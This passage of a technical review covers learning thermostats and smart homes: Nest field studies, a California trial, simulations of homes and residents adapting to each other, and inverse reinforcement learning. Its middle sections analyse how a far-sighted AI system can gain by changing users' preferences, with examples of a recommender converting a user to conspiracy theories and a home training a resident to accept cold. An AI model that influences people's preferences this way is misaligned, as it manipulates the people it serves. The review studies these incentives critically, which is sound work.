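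The number of adjustments also depends on how easy they are to make. A woman whose old thermostat was confusing used to wear a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than raise the temperature, but once she had a Nest, she changed the setting. Another participant turned up the heat from bed with his iPad. If a designer replaced a bad control with a good one, a system that counted overrides could appear to get worse while the residents became more comfortable.

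Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, in which the device learns from adjustments by default but lets the user mark any that it should ignore. This would be technically simple and would have handled the daughter's visit. It would have helped the father less, because his family didn't regard their settings as exceptions. Yang and Newman also note that people may not know at the time whether an adjustment is exceptional. They might know a week later, but the device would have to find a good moment to ask. More sensors could detect guests or humidity, though Yang and Newman argue that some preferences change too unpredictably to be learned from any amount of data.

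Most of these remedies require an attentive user. Yang and colleagues interviewed nine of the households again 12 to 21 months after installation and found that most people had stopped checking their schedules and energy records. In four of the nine homes, the thermostat wasn't doing what the residents believed. One man's Nest had been cooling his empty house to 80°F at weekends, although he let it reach 85°F when he was out on other days. A couple thought their two thermostats understood their needs, but one of the thermostats had no schedule. As with Mozer's lamps, a lack of corrections was poor evidence that the settings were right.

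### A randomised trial in California

The Nest studies describe how adjustments go wrong, but their samples are too small and unusual to show how often this happens or how serious the consequences are. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two field experiments with 1,385 households in California. Recruiters approached people at places such as malls and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. Households were then randomly assigned either to be offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat or to keep their old one.

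This thermostat learned how the heating and cooling system affected indoor temperatures, but residents programmed the schedule themselves. They could also override it temporarily, at the wall or from a phone. If an override used less energy than the schedule, as the thermostat's makers hoped, the device prompted residents to choose whether to make the change permanent. Brandon and colleagues mention no such prompt for overrides that used more energy.

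About 73% of the households offered a thermostat installed one. Brandon and colleagues used the random offer to isolate the thermostat's effect, rather than comparing households with and without the device, because people who go through with an installation may differ from those who don't. They essentially divided the difference in energy use between the two randomly chosen groups by the share that installed the thermostat. If the offer had cut average energy use by 1%, the effect per installed thermostat would be 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4%.

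The next table compares the results with engineering predictions for similar Californian homes. The last column comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2021).

| Energy | Predicted change | Measured change | Largest saving consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | 4.3% |
| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | 2.9% |

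Neither measured change was statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence against the predicted gas saving, which is outside the range consistent with the data. The evidence on electricity is weaker than Brandon and colleagues suggest, because a saving of 1.3% is well within the range. Both percentages are shares of the household's total use of that fuel, so they should be smaller than the figures manufacturers quote for heating and cooling alone. On 18 days when the utility asked customers to save power, however, homes with the new thermostat used 4.0% less electricity, although alerts from the state grid operator had no such effect.

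To find out why the savings hadn't appeared, Brandon and colleagues examined a log of nearly four million events from 372 of the thermostats. The temperatures residents scheduled were typically in line with the government's energy-saving advice of 68°F for heating and 78°F for cooling. But residents overrode these schedules 1.7 times a day on average, almost once for every two scheduled changes. Most overrides made the house warmer when the heating was on and cooler when the air conditioning was on. Brandon and colleagues conclude that people undid the benefits of their own schedules when they felt uncomfortable.

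This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on energy use. The log covers July 2012 to January 2013, when the thermostats were new, and the Nest owners had also adjusted theirs most in the first months. Nobody logged the old thermostats in the other group, so the trial can't show that the new device led people to adjust their thermostats more.

Comparisons within the group that was offered a thermostat only partly support the explanation. In the 2021 version, homes in northern California that programmed more temperature changes than the median used about 10% less gas than the homes without the new device. Homes with few overrides showed no consistent saving. The tenth of homes with the most overrides used about 0.41 therms more gas a day, against an average of 1.5 in the comparison group. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons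 as cause and effect, because the households chose how to use their thermostats. For example, a family that feels the cold may both override more and burn more gas.

### The schedule or the override

The trial recorded two versions of what each household wanted, the schedule and the overrides. People wrote the schedule in advance, while the app showed them how efficient their settings were and how those settings compared with similar households'. They made the overrides later, when they were in the room and could feel the temperature. As with the resident who trained herself to open the shutters at 8:00, a controller that follows the overrides abandons the schedule, though here the schedule may have been too optimistic.

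Brandon and colleagues mostly treat the overrides as a failure to use the device as intended, comparing the households to patients who don't take their medicine. That makes sense if the aim is to save energy, but they also accept that households care about more than energy, and the trial's main outcome was metered energy use. The households may have used the new thermostat to become more comfortable on about the same amount of energy, which would be a benefit, or it may equally have left them no better off.

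A few households planned to override their schedules. To avoid heating an empty house, they scheduled the heating at about 55°F in the morning, which in effect turned it off, and turned it up by hand when they got home at varying times in the afternoon or evening. The schedule suited them, even though their overrides, often more than 10°F above it, look like severe complaints. If a learning thermostat copied a 5 pm override into the schedule, it would waste three hours of heating on a day when everyone came home at eight.

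Energy results were better in a Washington State pilot, in which the Bonneville Power Administration and a local utility tested the Nest in homes with heat pumps between 2013 and 2015. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports significant savings in the average home, with lower indoor temperatures and shorter heat pump run times, but wide variation between homes. After getting a Nest, people changed their temperature settings both up and down. The Nest also appeared to change how the heat pumps cycled on and off, and some of the savings may have come from that rather than from learning about the residents. The pilot doesn't contradict the California result because it used a different device.

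### Lowering the temperature a little at a time

A thermostat that learns from manual adjustments can increase energy use even when each adjustment reflects what the resident wants at the time. Suppose the evening schedule is 68°F, and the resident turns it up to 71°F on one unusually cold night. The thermostat repeats the change on later evenings. She would be just as content with 68°F on most of them, but 71°F isn't uncomfortable enough for her to get up and lower it. Yang and colleagues warn that a thermostat trained this way may favour comfort over savings, because the wish for immediate comfort often outweighs the broader goal of using less energy.

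The Adaptive House countered this drift by testing cheaper settings about 5% of the time. In 2013 Nest introduced a feature with a similar purpose. According to Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013), it adjusts the schedule over several weeks until the home uses 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Users can change the temperature or the schedule back at any time.

SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A*, a filing by a Californian gas utility, cites Nest's results from Massachusetts in the winter of 2015. About 54% of eligible thermostats completed the three-week process, and participants' settings fell by an average of 1.3°F. That is about a sixteenth of a degree a day, which, like gradual dimming, is easy to miss. If people were comfortable at the end, the feature had saved energy in a way they would never have found by turning the dial, but the completion rate can't show whether they were comfortable.

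Manufacturers can now add features like these to thermostats that are already on the wall. Wilmot (2026), in *Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature is coming to Honeywell Home's smart thermostats*, reports that Resideo plans to add Apple's Adaptive Temperature Control to three Honeywell Home models, the ElitePRO, X7S and X8S, in early 2027. Owners will get it through a software update and won't need an installer. The Nest buyers had chosen a learning thermostat and spent the first weeks watching what it did, but owners may notice an update much less. Resideo could also test the feature easily by releasing it first to a random half of willing owners, as in the California trial, and asking both halves how comfortable they were.

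## A simulated home penalised for corrections, and its changed occupants

People adapt to learning controllers while the controllers adapt to them, although Mozer had assumed that a controller doesn't change what people do. One Nest owner walked past his thermostat every hour so that it would detect him, and MavHome's resident gradually changed his day to fit the automation. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2022) examined this mutual adaptation in simulation. The resident learns by reinforcement learning, and the home learns by Q-learning and loses one point whenever the resident corrects its settings.

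The team modelled four residents. Two spent less time on the settings once the home was active, and two spent more. Some residents also began switching between activities in ways the team hadn't expected. Rivest, of the Royal Military College of Canada, explains in BINUS University's *How Smart Homes Alter Human Behavior* (2022) that the home and the human are both trying to maximise a reward, so the team wondered whether the human's behaviour could change.

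### Two learners in one house

The home works much like the hall lamp's controller. It reads the temperature, the humidity and the resident's current activity, and learns which settings to choose for each activity.

The resident divides her time between rest, leisure and exercise, and can change the temperature and humidity herself. She learns at two levels. At the upper level she picks an activity, and at the lower level she learns how long to continue it and when to leave. Since an activity can last for many time steps, Suman and colleagues use a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which a single choice can take a varying amount of time. The standard Q-learning update for a choice that lasts k steps is

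new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three steps of leisure worth 1 point each count for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the value of what follows is multiplied by about 0.73. If the room becomes uncomfortable halfway through, leisure is worth less, and the simulated occupant may learn to do something else first.

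Her comfort depends on the *predicted mean vote* (PMV), a formula that the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed around 1970. It estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The inputs are air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. The formula is

PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

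M is the heat the body produces, in watts per square metre of skin. L is the thermal load, the difference between that heat and what the body would lose to the room at a comfortable skin temperature and sweat rate. Someone sitting quietly produces about 58 watts per square metre, so the bracket comes to about 0.066, and a surplus of 7 or 8 watts per square metre raises the PMV to +0.5. Building engineers often treat the range from −0.5 to +0.5 as comfortable. Exercise raises M several times over, so a room that suits someone reading can be much too hot for someone on an exercise bike.

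PMV predicts the average vote of a group, and individuals can differ from it. Fanger also gave a formula for how many will be dissatisfied, which predicts about 5% even at a PMV of exactly 0 and about 10% at ±0.5. A real resident may belong to that minority every day, but the simulation uses PMV to define its resident's comfort, and discomfort drives her corrections. It therefore leaves out the visiting daughters, accidental presses and misunderstandings about furnaces that made real adjustments so hard to interpret. If a home trained on corrections does badly even in this simulation, those complications can't be the reason.

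Suman and colleagues gave their residents two reward functions. Under the first, residents 1 and 2 learn to complete their activities and to choose the settings that make them most comfortable. The second, used for residents 3 and 4, also rewards them for leaving an uncomfortable room. Residents 3 and 4 also have a different comfort range, the range of PMV values that counts as comfortable.

### Four residents, two outcomes

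Each resident trained for 350 episodes and then lived with the home for another 150. The team repeated the whole procedure 50 times, which matters because a single run of two learning programs can turn out well or badly by luck. The preprint version, *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (2021), gives these results:

| Resident | Steps spent on settings, without home | With home | Resident's mean reward, without home | With home |
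|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| 3 | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| 4 | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

The home worked as intended for the first two residents. Their time spent on settings fell by 48% and 38%, and neither lost any reward, although the second gained only one point. The third resident spent 38% more time on settings, and reward fell by a quarter. The fourth spent 18% more and lost about a fifth of her reward.

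The preprint's text on the fourth resident contradicts this table. The journal version's abstract lists increased time spent changing the settings as one of the home's unexpected effects, which fits the table, but it doesn't identify the residents affected. It is therefore safer to base an argument on the third resident.

Extra time at the controls explains little of what residents 3 and 4 lost, assuming each step affected them about as much as it affected residents 1 and 2. Resident 1 gained 7 points while saving 10 steps, or 0.7 points a step, and resident 2 gained 0.2 points a step. At 0.7 points a step, resident 3's 10 extra steps would account for only 7 of the 67 points she lost, and resident 4's extra steps for about 3 of 54. The comparison is rough because the two pairs have different reward functions, but most of the loss probably came from something else, such as discomfort or interrupted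 activities, which the home's penalty of one point per correction doesn't measure.

Rivest calls the outcome "the opposite of the smart home objective", since people spent more time changing temperatures and activities than they would have without the home. According to BINUS University, this happened when the home was "just a bit off" in predicting the person's preferences. This fits the home's training on a generic resident. The preprint reports that the home could anticipate the wishes of residents whose rewards resembled the generic resident's, but Residents 3 and 4 had different rewards.

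### Paid to walk out

The preprint attributes the switching to "small variations in the human model reward structures", but the third and fourth residents differ from the first two in two ways, neither of which is obviously small. A simulated resident who is rewarded for leaving an uncomfortable room is likely to leave it, so part of the "changed human behaviour" may come from a flaw in her reward function.

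An invented example shows how much the bonus could explain. In it, the resident earns 1 point for each comfortable step of an activity, and nothing for an uncomfortable step or one spent on the settings. Without automation, she sets the room once and then averages close to 1 point a step. If the home keeps returning to the generic resident's settings, she spends three steps fixing the room and gets three comfortable steps before the home changes it back, so her average falls to 3 / 6 = 0.5.

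If the occupant gets a bonus of 0.6 points each time she leaves an uncomfortable room, she stops adjusting the settings and instead walks from one badly set room to the next, which earns her more. Without the automated home she would never do this, because staying in a comfortable room earns her 1 point. She loses roughly half her reward with or without the bonus, so in this example the poorly fitted home causes the loss, and the bonus determines whether she responds by adjusting the settings or by leaving.

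If the bonus were larger than 1, the resident would seek out uncomfortable rooms even without a home, and we would learn nothing about homes from the simulation. The published rewards suggest that Suman and colleagues' residents weren't gaining in this way once the home arrived. Residents 3 and 4 did much worse with the home by their own reward functions, even counting any bonus for leaving. That is a good reason not to dismiss the whole result as an artefact of the bonus.

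The comfort range is the other possible cause. A resident with a narrow range finds more rooms uncomfortable, so she has more reasons to adjust the settings or leave. The preprint reports a rerun of one of its two-resident experiments with a narrow comfort range. Both residents switched activities more often even without the home, so the home can't have caused that switching. To separate the causes, the team would need to test one resident with the old reward and the new comfort range, and another with the new reward and the old range, each with and without the home.

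The loss of reward is therefore better evidence against the home than the switching is, but it covers only a brief period of adjustment. The residents had 350 episodes to learn their habits and 150 to revise them. Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning finds the best values assumes that an action's consequences stay the same, but here each learner keeps changing the consequences for the other. With more time, some of the lost reward might have returned, or the two might have kept changing settings in response to each other.

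### Two people at one set of controls

The team also put pairs of residents in the home. Some pairs behaved normally, while others showed the same switching and extra adjustment as the single residents. When the residents in a pair had different preferences, they reordered their tasks to spend less time changing the temperature.

The reordering can look harmful even when it benefits both residents. Two flatmates who share a thermostat, for example, might sensibly agree to exercise at the same time so that neither has to read in a room cooled for the other's workout. The shared controls have changed their day, but both may be better off. The same change could also result from one flatmate always giving way. The number of corrections falls in both cases, so telling them apart requires each resident's separate reward.

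### Adapting badly or profiting from the change

A home can change its occupant's habits by mistake, when it sets the room wrongly and she works around it. The Nest owner's hourly walks were a change of this kind. Such changes come from inaccuracy, so a better predictor should reduce them. A home can also score better because its occupant has changed, for example if she stops complaining about a cold room. A learning controller may then come to favour whatever brings that change about, and a better predictor could make this problem worse.

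Suman and colleagues' results look like the first case. They don't report the home's reward, but the time spent on settings gives a rough estimate of it. If each of those steps counts as a correction, the home lost about 36 points with the third resident. A home that did nothing would have lost about 26, because she adjusted the settings that much without it. With the fourth resident the figures are 26 and 22. The home did worse by its own measure after the residents changed, so their new behaviour wasn't increasing its reward.

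In principle, the home could have accepted corrections early on to make the resident more docile later. The published averages show no such later gain. To look for one, researchers could freeze the resident's behaviour as it was before the home arrived, let the home learn to serve her, and compare its score with what it earns from a resident who can change. If the home scores higher with the changeable resident while her own reward is lower, it is benefiting at her expense.

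The simulated residents' preferences also never changed, because each resident's reward function was fixed throughout the experiment. Their policies did change. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether a home can disrupt people's routines, but not about whether it can change what they want.

### When changing the resident pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual decision process by letting a person's reward function change over time. The symbol θ stands for her *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges an outcome. An action by the AI system can change θ as well as the state of the world.

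Judging whether a system influenced someone requires knowing what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person's reward if the probabilities of her possible sequences of cognitive states differ from those under inaction. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for it influences her reward. A system with a suboptimal policy can therefore influence someone even when its objective creates no incentive to do so.

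In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the system scores -100 for the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. The system's total is therefore zero after two steps and positive after three. If it maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

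A penalty for corrections resembles this objective, because each correction reflects the resident's preferences that day. Suppose she likes the house at 21°C in the evening, and the controller loses 0.6 points for heating it from 19°C to 21°C. If the controller heats the house, she never touches the dial. If it leaves the house at 19°C, she turns up the heating every evening, and the controller loses 1 point for the correction and 0.6 for the heat. After 20 such evenings she buys a thick jumper and comes to prefer 19°C, and from then on the controller loses nothing.

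Over H evenings, serving her costs 0.6H and changing her costs 20 × 1.6 = 32. Changing her is cheaper if H is 54 or more. With discounting, it is cheaper when

1.6 × (1 − γ²⁰) < 0.6

which requires γ to exceed about 0.977 per evening. For a controller that decides every ten minutes, that corresponds to more than 0.9998 per decision. At the hall lamp's γ of 0.9, a reward a full day away counts for less than a millionth of its value, so this controller would have no reason to let her freeze.

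Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the person has two possible reward functions, each action's effect is certain, and the change can't be reversed. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than the best it can earn without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change the person. In the example, the average is 0 per evening after the change and −0.6 without it.

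The same condition shows when a home has nothing to gain from changing its residents. If a home is penalised only for corrections and has one predictable resident whose wishes it can always meet, its best average score is already zero, and no change in her could improve it. If energy use is also penalised, the resident is unpredictable, or two residents want different temperatures, some loss is unavoidable, and the home's score then depends on who the residents are. Mozer's house and the Brussels espresso machine both penalised their controllers for energy use, so a far-sighted version of either could have had an incentive to change the people it served.

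A penalty for corrections also differs from Bob's ratings because it doesn't measure whether the resident is satisfied. Bob comes to like the conspiracy theories, but the controller gains as much from a resident who is still cold and has given up on the dial as from one who has grown to like 19°C.

Planning less far ahead would remove the incentive in the jumper example, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't always work. In their example, clickbait earns a recommender system more reward immediately but loses the user's trust later. The system will keep choosing clickbait if it plans only one step ahead, but can learn to avoid it if it plans further. A home might similarly overheat the bedroom to prevent a complaint tonight, and gradually accustom the resident to a temperature she would never have asked for.

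### Whose preference should count

If the resident wanted 21°C in October and is happy with 19°C in March, someone has to decide which of her judgements the home should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
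| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still influence her |
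| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could come to hold | May permit only inaction |

Fulfilling a wish can change the person who had it, so the initial reward is less safe than it looks, even though a system that serves only the resident's original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet makes him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

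The last objective in the table includes a test called *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Each of Suman and colleagues' residents has only one reward function, so the test is simple. The home passes with residents 1 and 2 and fails with residents 3 and 4. A home that switched itself off whenever a resident was doing worse than before would have passed with all four.

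That rule works in a simulation because the team can read the resident's reward. In a real house, the home would need other evidence of how she was doing, and "before" gets harder to define after a few years. Real changes of preference would also make the test stricter. In the jumper example, the October resident prefers the winter she would have had without a learning controller to one at 19°C, so the policy fails even if the March resident is delighted.

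*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes *bounded influence*, which allows a system to shift people's preferences but limits both the change in each step and the total change over a period. To measure a change, a designer can treat preferences as a probability distribution over choices and calculate how far it has moved. One suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the probability must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. If a household's preferred temperatures all drop by 1.3°F, the distance is 1.3°F.

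Both bounds are necessary. Nest's Seasonal Savings lowered participants' settings by about a sixteenth of a degree a day, which would satisfy almost any daily limit. A feature that did this all year would lower them by more than 20°F, and only a limit on the total would stop it. But thermostat settings aren't quite the same as preferences, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. A 3°F drop may be fine for someone who is happy to buy a jumper, while half a degree may be too much for someone who is ill. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that preferences change naturally and is mainly concerned with large or rapid shifts driven by the system, especially ones that leave people worse off.

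### Recognising the resident by her settings

The team's follow-up addresses bad adaptation. In *Impact of Reinforcement Learning Enabled Smart Homes on Humans*, a thesis covering both projects, Suman writes that the first home lacked personalisation because it could not represent who was in the room. The revised home treats the resident's identity as hidden and estimates it from the settings she prefers during each activity.

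The home keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible resident, and revises it with each new observation. In the simplest version, each probability changes according to

new belief in resident i ∝ old belief in i × probability that i would make this choice

where ∝ means that the home rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two people are equally likely to be at home. Ann sets 20°C for 70% of her workouts, and Beth does so for 20% of hers. If somebody exercising sets 20°C, the probability that it is Ann rises from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10) = 78%. If the same person then rests at a humidity that Ann chooses twice as often as Beth, it rises to 88%. The home can then use what it has learned about Ann.

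In simulation, the revised home identified the right person 98% of the time with two possible occupants, 91% with three, 76% with four and 67% with five. Guessing at random among equally likely people would give 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, so the home did clearly better than chance even with five occupants. Confusing two residents who like the same settings would make neither uncomfortable. Mistaking someone who likes 18°C for someone who likes 24°C matters much more, but both errors lower the accuracy figure equally.

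This is a sensible remedy for a home that has trained on the wrong person, and it would have helped the father who didn't want his Nest to learn from his family. But it depends on residents' preferences being stable and different from one another. A resident with a fever may look like her flatmate, and if the home has already changed the settings she chooses, it will use those new choices to identify her. Identifying her correctly also leaves the penalty unchanged. A home with an energy cost and a long enough planning horizon would still have the incentive in the jumper example, and could target the resident it had identified.

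Another difficulty is that a resident may still be learning what she likes, particularly in a new home. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. They first assume only that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average reward she misses by not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero over time.

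In the simplest setting, where the resident faces the same choice repeatedly, an observer can do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is best. If the reward she misses over 400 evenings adds up to at most 20 points, always copying her previous choice misses at most 21, or about 0.05 an evening. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she values each option. A home could learn that she settles on 21°C without learning whether 19°C would make her slightly uncomfortable or miserable, which it needs to know to weigh her comfort against the heating bill.

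They can infer more with a stronger assumption, that she picks better options more often by a known formula and that her estimates of their value become accurate over time. From how often she chooses each option, the observer can then work out how much she values it relative to the others. In both cases the observer only watches, but Suman and colleagues' home changed the room while its residents were learning, so their choices depended partly on what the home had just done.

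## Learning the reward from behaviour or from a comfort model

How much a resident values warmth is hard to infer from the temperatures she chooses. Some designers have tried anyway, because otherwise they have to make up a number for it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces its subject with a typical made-up reward, in which a thermostat gets +1 when the room is within 2°F of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Even if the resident picked the 70, the designer decided that 72°F gets the full reward and 73°F gets none.

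*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's actions, looking for one that would make those actions the best available. A household robot in 2014 and an appliance scheduler in 2023 learned their rewards this way. A heating controller from August 2026 instead used a model trained on people's reports of whether they wanted to be warmer or cooler.

### Working backwards from the switch

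Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their basic condition is that each action the person took must be worth at least as much, in discounted reward, as any alternative. Suppose the resident turns on the lamp in a dark hall, and only the current time slot counts. The condition is then

R(lit) ≥ R(dark)

Rewards of +1 and −1 satisfy this, but so do 0.01 and 0, or 1,000 and 3. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the all-zero reward is always a possible solution. If every reward is zero, every action is as good as any other.

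Ng and Russell therefore add rules for choosing among the solutions. They look for the reward that makes the observed action beat the next best one by the widest margin, subtract a penalty λ for large rewards, and limit how large any reward can be. With a limit of 1, the hall problem becomes

maximise [R(lit) − R(dark)] − λ × (|R(lit)| + |R(dark)|)

If λ is below 1, the answer is R(lit) = 1 and R(dark) = −1, the widest gap the limits allow. If λ is above 1, both rewards are zero. The calculation doesn't include how strongly the resident feels about the dark. The +1 and −1 match the hall designer's own values, but they come from the limit somebody placed on the size of the rewards.

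More varied data would help. Suppose the price of electricity changes from day to day, and she lights the hall when it is 20 cents a kilowatt-hour but walks through in the dark when it is 60. Running a 10-watt lamp for ten minutes costs 0.03 cents at the lower price and 0.1 cents at the higher one, so a lit hall must be worth between 0.03 and 0.1 cents to her. This inference only works if she knows the price and acts on it.

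A controller may also do well without finding the right reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as hours of light and kilowatt-hours used. If a controller produces the same total of each feature as the person did, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng show that their method comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward. In a home the expert is the resident, so the guarantee is only that the controller will do about as well as she did. It can also reproduce her mistakes, such as years of overheating the bedroom.

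### A robot that watched one room for a week

Kun Li and Max Meng of the Chinese University of Hong Kong built on this method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home*. Their small wheeled robot learned its operator's preferences for room temperature. It read a thermometer and the air conditioner's switches with a camera, checked the door with a depth sensor, tracked anyone in the room, and downloaded the weather. It recorded this data every half hour for seven days in late July.

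The robot inferred a reward in five steps:

1. Divide the record at each moment when the operator appears.
2. If the operator changes nothing, mark the preceding states as agreeable and give them a positive reward. If the operator changes something, mark them as disagreeable and give them a negative one.
3. Group objects that tend to change together into five clusters, and create a feature for each combination of cluster states, 648 in all.
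4. Find the feature weights that separate the agreeable states from the disagreeable ones by the widest margin.
5. Choose the actions that lead to the best-scoring states.

After each day, the robot added the operator's corrections to its data and learned a new reward. The baseline was a simpler program that stored every agreeable state and tried to move the room to the nearest one. Li and Meng report that the learned reward was slightly better at judging whether a state was agreeable and much better at choosing actions. The baseline often selected a state that no available action could produce. The learned reward improved when the robot could observe more objects, but both programs became less accurate when it had more possible actions. Accuracy also dropped on the third day, when it rained for the first time.

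A week provides very little data for this method. At 49 records a day, the robot had 343 by the end, about half as many as the 648 weights it was fitting, so the margin rule must have determined much of the result.

Step 2 also treats inaction as approval, as Mozer's lighting controller did, and extends that approval to times when nobody was there. If the room is at 30°C at midnight and 26°C at eight, when the operator walks in and leaves the switches alone, the robot marks both temperatures as agreeable. It also assumes that whoever is in the room is the operator, so a visitor's adjustments would count as the operator's.

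The robot was judged by whether it agreed with a real person, a test that most of these systems lack. But it had no arm, so Li and Meng simulated its actions, and the operator never sat in a room that the robot had adjusted.

### Appliances that wait for cheaper power

Some electricity companies pay households to use less power at busy times, an arrangement called *demand response*. A controller that manages this for a household needs to know how much a late wash or a warmer living room bothers the people who live there. In *Learning a Reward Function for User-Preferred Appliance Scheduling*, Čović, Cremer and Pandžić (2023) criticise other researchers for writing the discomfort function in advance and often choosing its weights arbitrarily. They argue that one function won't fit every household, or even the same household in the morning and the evening. This objection also applies to the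 espresso machine's constants.

Their method starts with a record of how the household cut its consumption, and with a random policy for comparison. It then repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find the weights on six candidate reward terms that make the household's behaviour outscore all the other policies on the list by the most.
2. Train a controller on the reward that those weights define.
3. Add the controller's policy to the list.

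The candidate terms combine two ways of counting earnings with three ways of counting discomfort. Earnings can reflect either reductions in consumption alone or both reductions and increases. Discomfort can be zero, proportional to the disruption, or proportional to its square.

For data, Čović and colleagues used the Pecan Street records, which cover the individual appliances of 25 households from April to November 2018. None of these households was providing demand response, so the records couldn't show what people would put up with. Čović and colleagues therefore wrote a reward themselves:

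r = price × max(0, usual use − actual use) − w × (cut in air conditioning)² − Σ wₘ × (delay of appliance m)²

They trained a controller on this reward and treated its choices as the household's past behaviour. Their method is meant to work without a predefined discomfort function, and they tested it by checking whether it could imitate the effects of one. This is a sensible first test because the right answer is known, and they say that real records should replace the simulated ones where available. However, the simulated household never made human mistakes such as forgetting the washing or misreading the price.

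The learned controller matched the target behaviour exactly on a day with few appliances running, and its average error was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 on a day when all of them were running. After training on about six months of data, its average error over 31 test days was 0.144, with daily errors ranging from 0.021 to 0.277. The correlation between its cuts and the target's ranged from 0.59 to 0.96.

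They then tested five invented households. For four of them, the true reward was exactly one of the six candidate terms. The fifth household's reward matched none of the six terms, and the errors for that household were about as large on average but varied more from day to day.

The study doesn't compare the learned controller with one that uses a fixed, guessed reward, so the errors show that the method roughly works but not that inferring the reward beats guessing it. The error measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. In one quarter-hour on 8 August, the learned controller failed to charge the electric car when the target policy charged it. It also skipped some of the target policy's cuts in air conditioning. A resident who has to leave early might care a great deal about the car and not at all about the rest. Čović and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective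 standard for a satisfactory result, because one household may be happy if half its wishes are met and another may expect all of them to be.

### A predictor in place of the person

Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, started from an existing dataset of stated preferences, in which 14 people wore sensors during everyday life and said whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or unchanged. The sensors measured heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the temperature close to the body. A nearby weather station supplied the outdoor conditions.

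For each person, Ihianle and colleagues trained a model that turns these readings into a probability for each of the three votes. They trained it on the earlier part of the person's record and tested it on the last fifth. A learning controller then chose a change between −5 and +5 degrees at each step and received the reward

R = w₁ × P(no change wanted) − w₂ × (size of the change) − w₃ × (1 if the action differs from the last one) − w₄ × (estimated energy)

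The probability is the model's prediction after the controller has acted. The data come from people, but the designers chose the four weights. They decided how to weigh predicted comfort against each degree of adjustment, just as the Brussels group decided how much a coffee was worth.

The models predicted about 71% of votes correctly on average, but accuracy ranged from 39% to 93% across individuals. High accuracy can also be misleading. For one participant, the chosen model was right 89% of the time, but its other scores exactly match those of a model that always gives the most common answer. A controller rewarded by such a model learns almost nothing about when that person is uncomfortable.

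Ihianle and colleagues compared three learners. The contextual bandit considers only the immediate reward and served as the baseline. The other two were Q-learning and a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network in place of the table. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the models that used an hour of weather data:

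| Controller | Reward | Predicted comfort | Steps with no change | Actions matching the vote | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | 89.9 | 0.70 | 82% | 62% | 0.04 |
| Q-learning | 84.4 | 0.67 | 98% | 69% | −0.01 |
| Deep Q-network | 84.4 | 0.68 | 39% | 44% | 0.13 |

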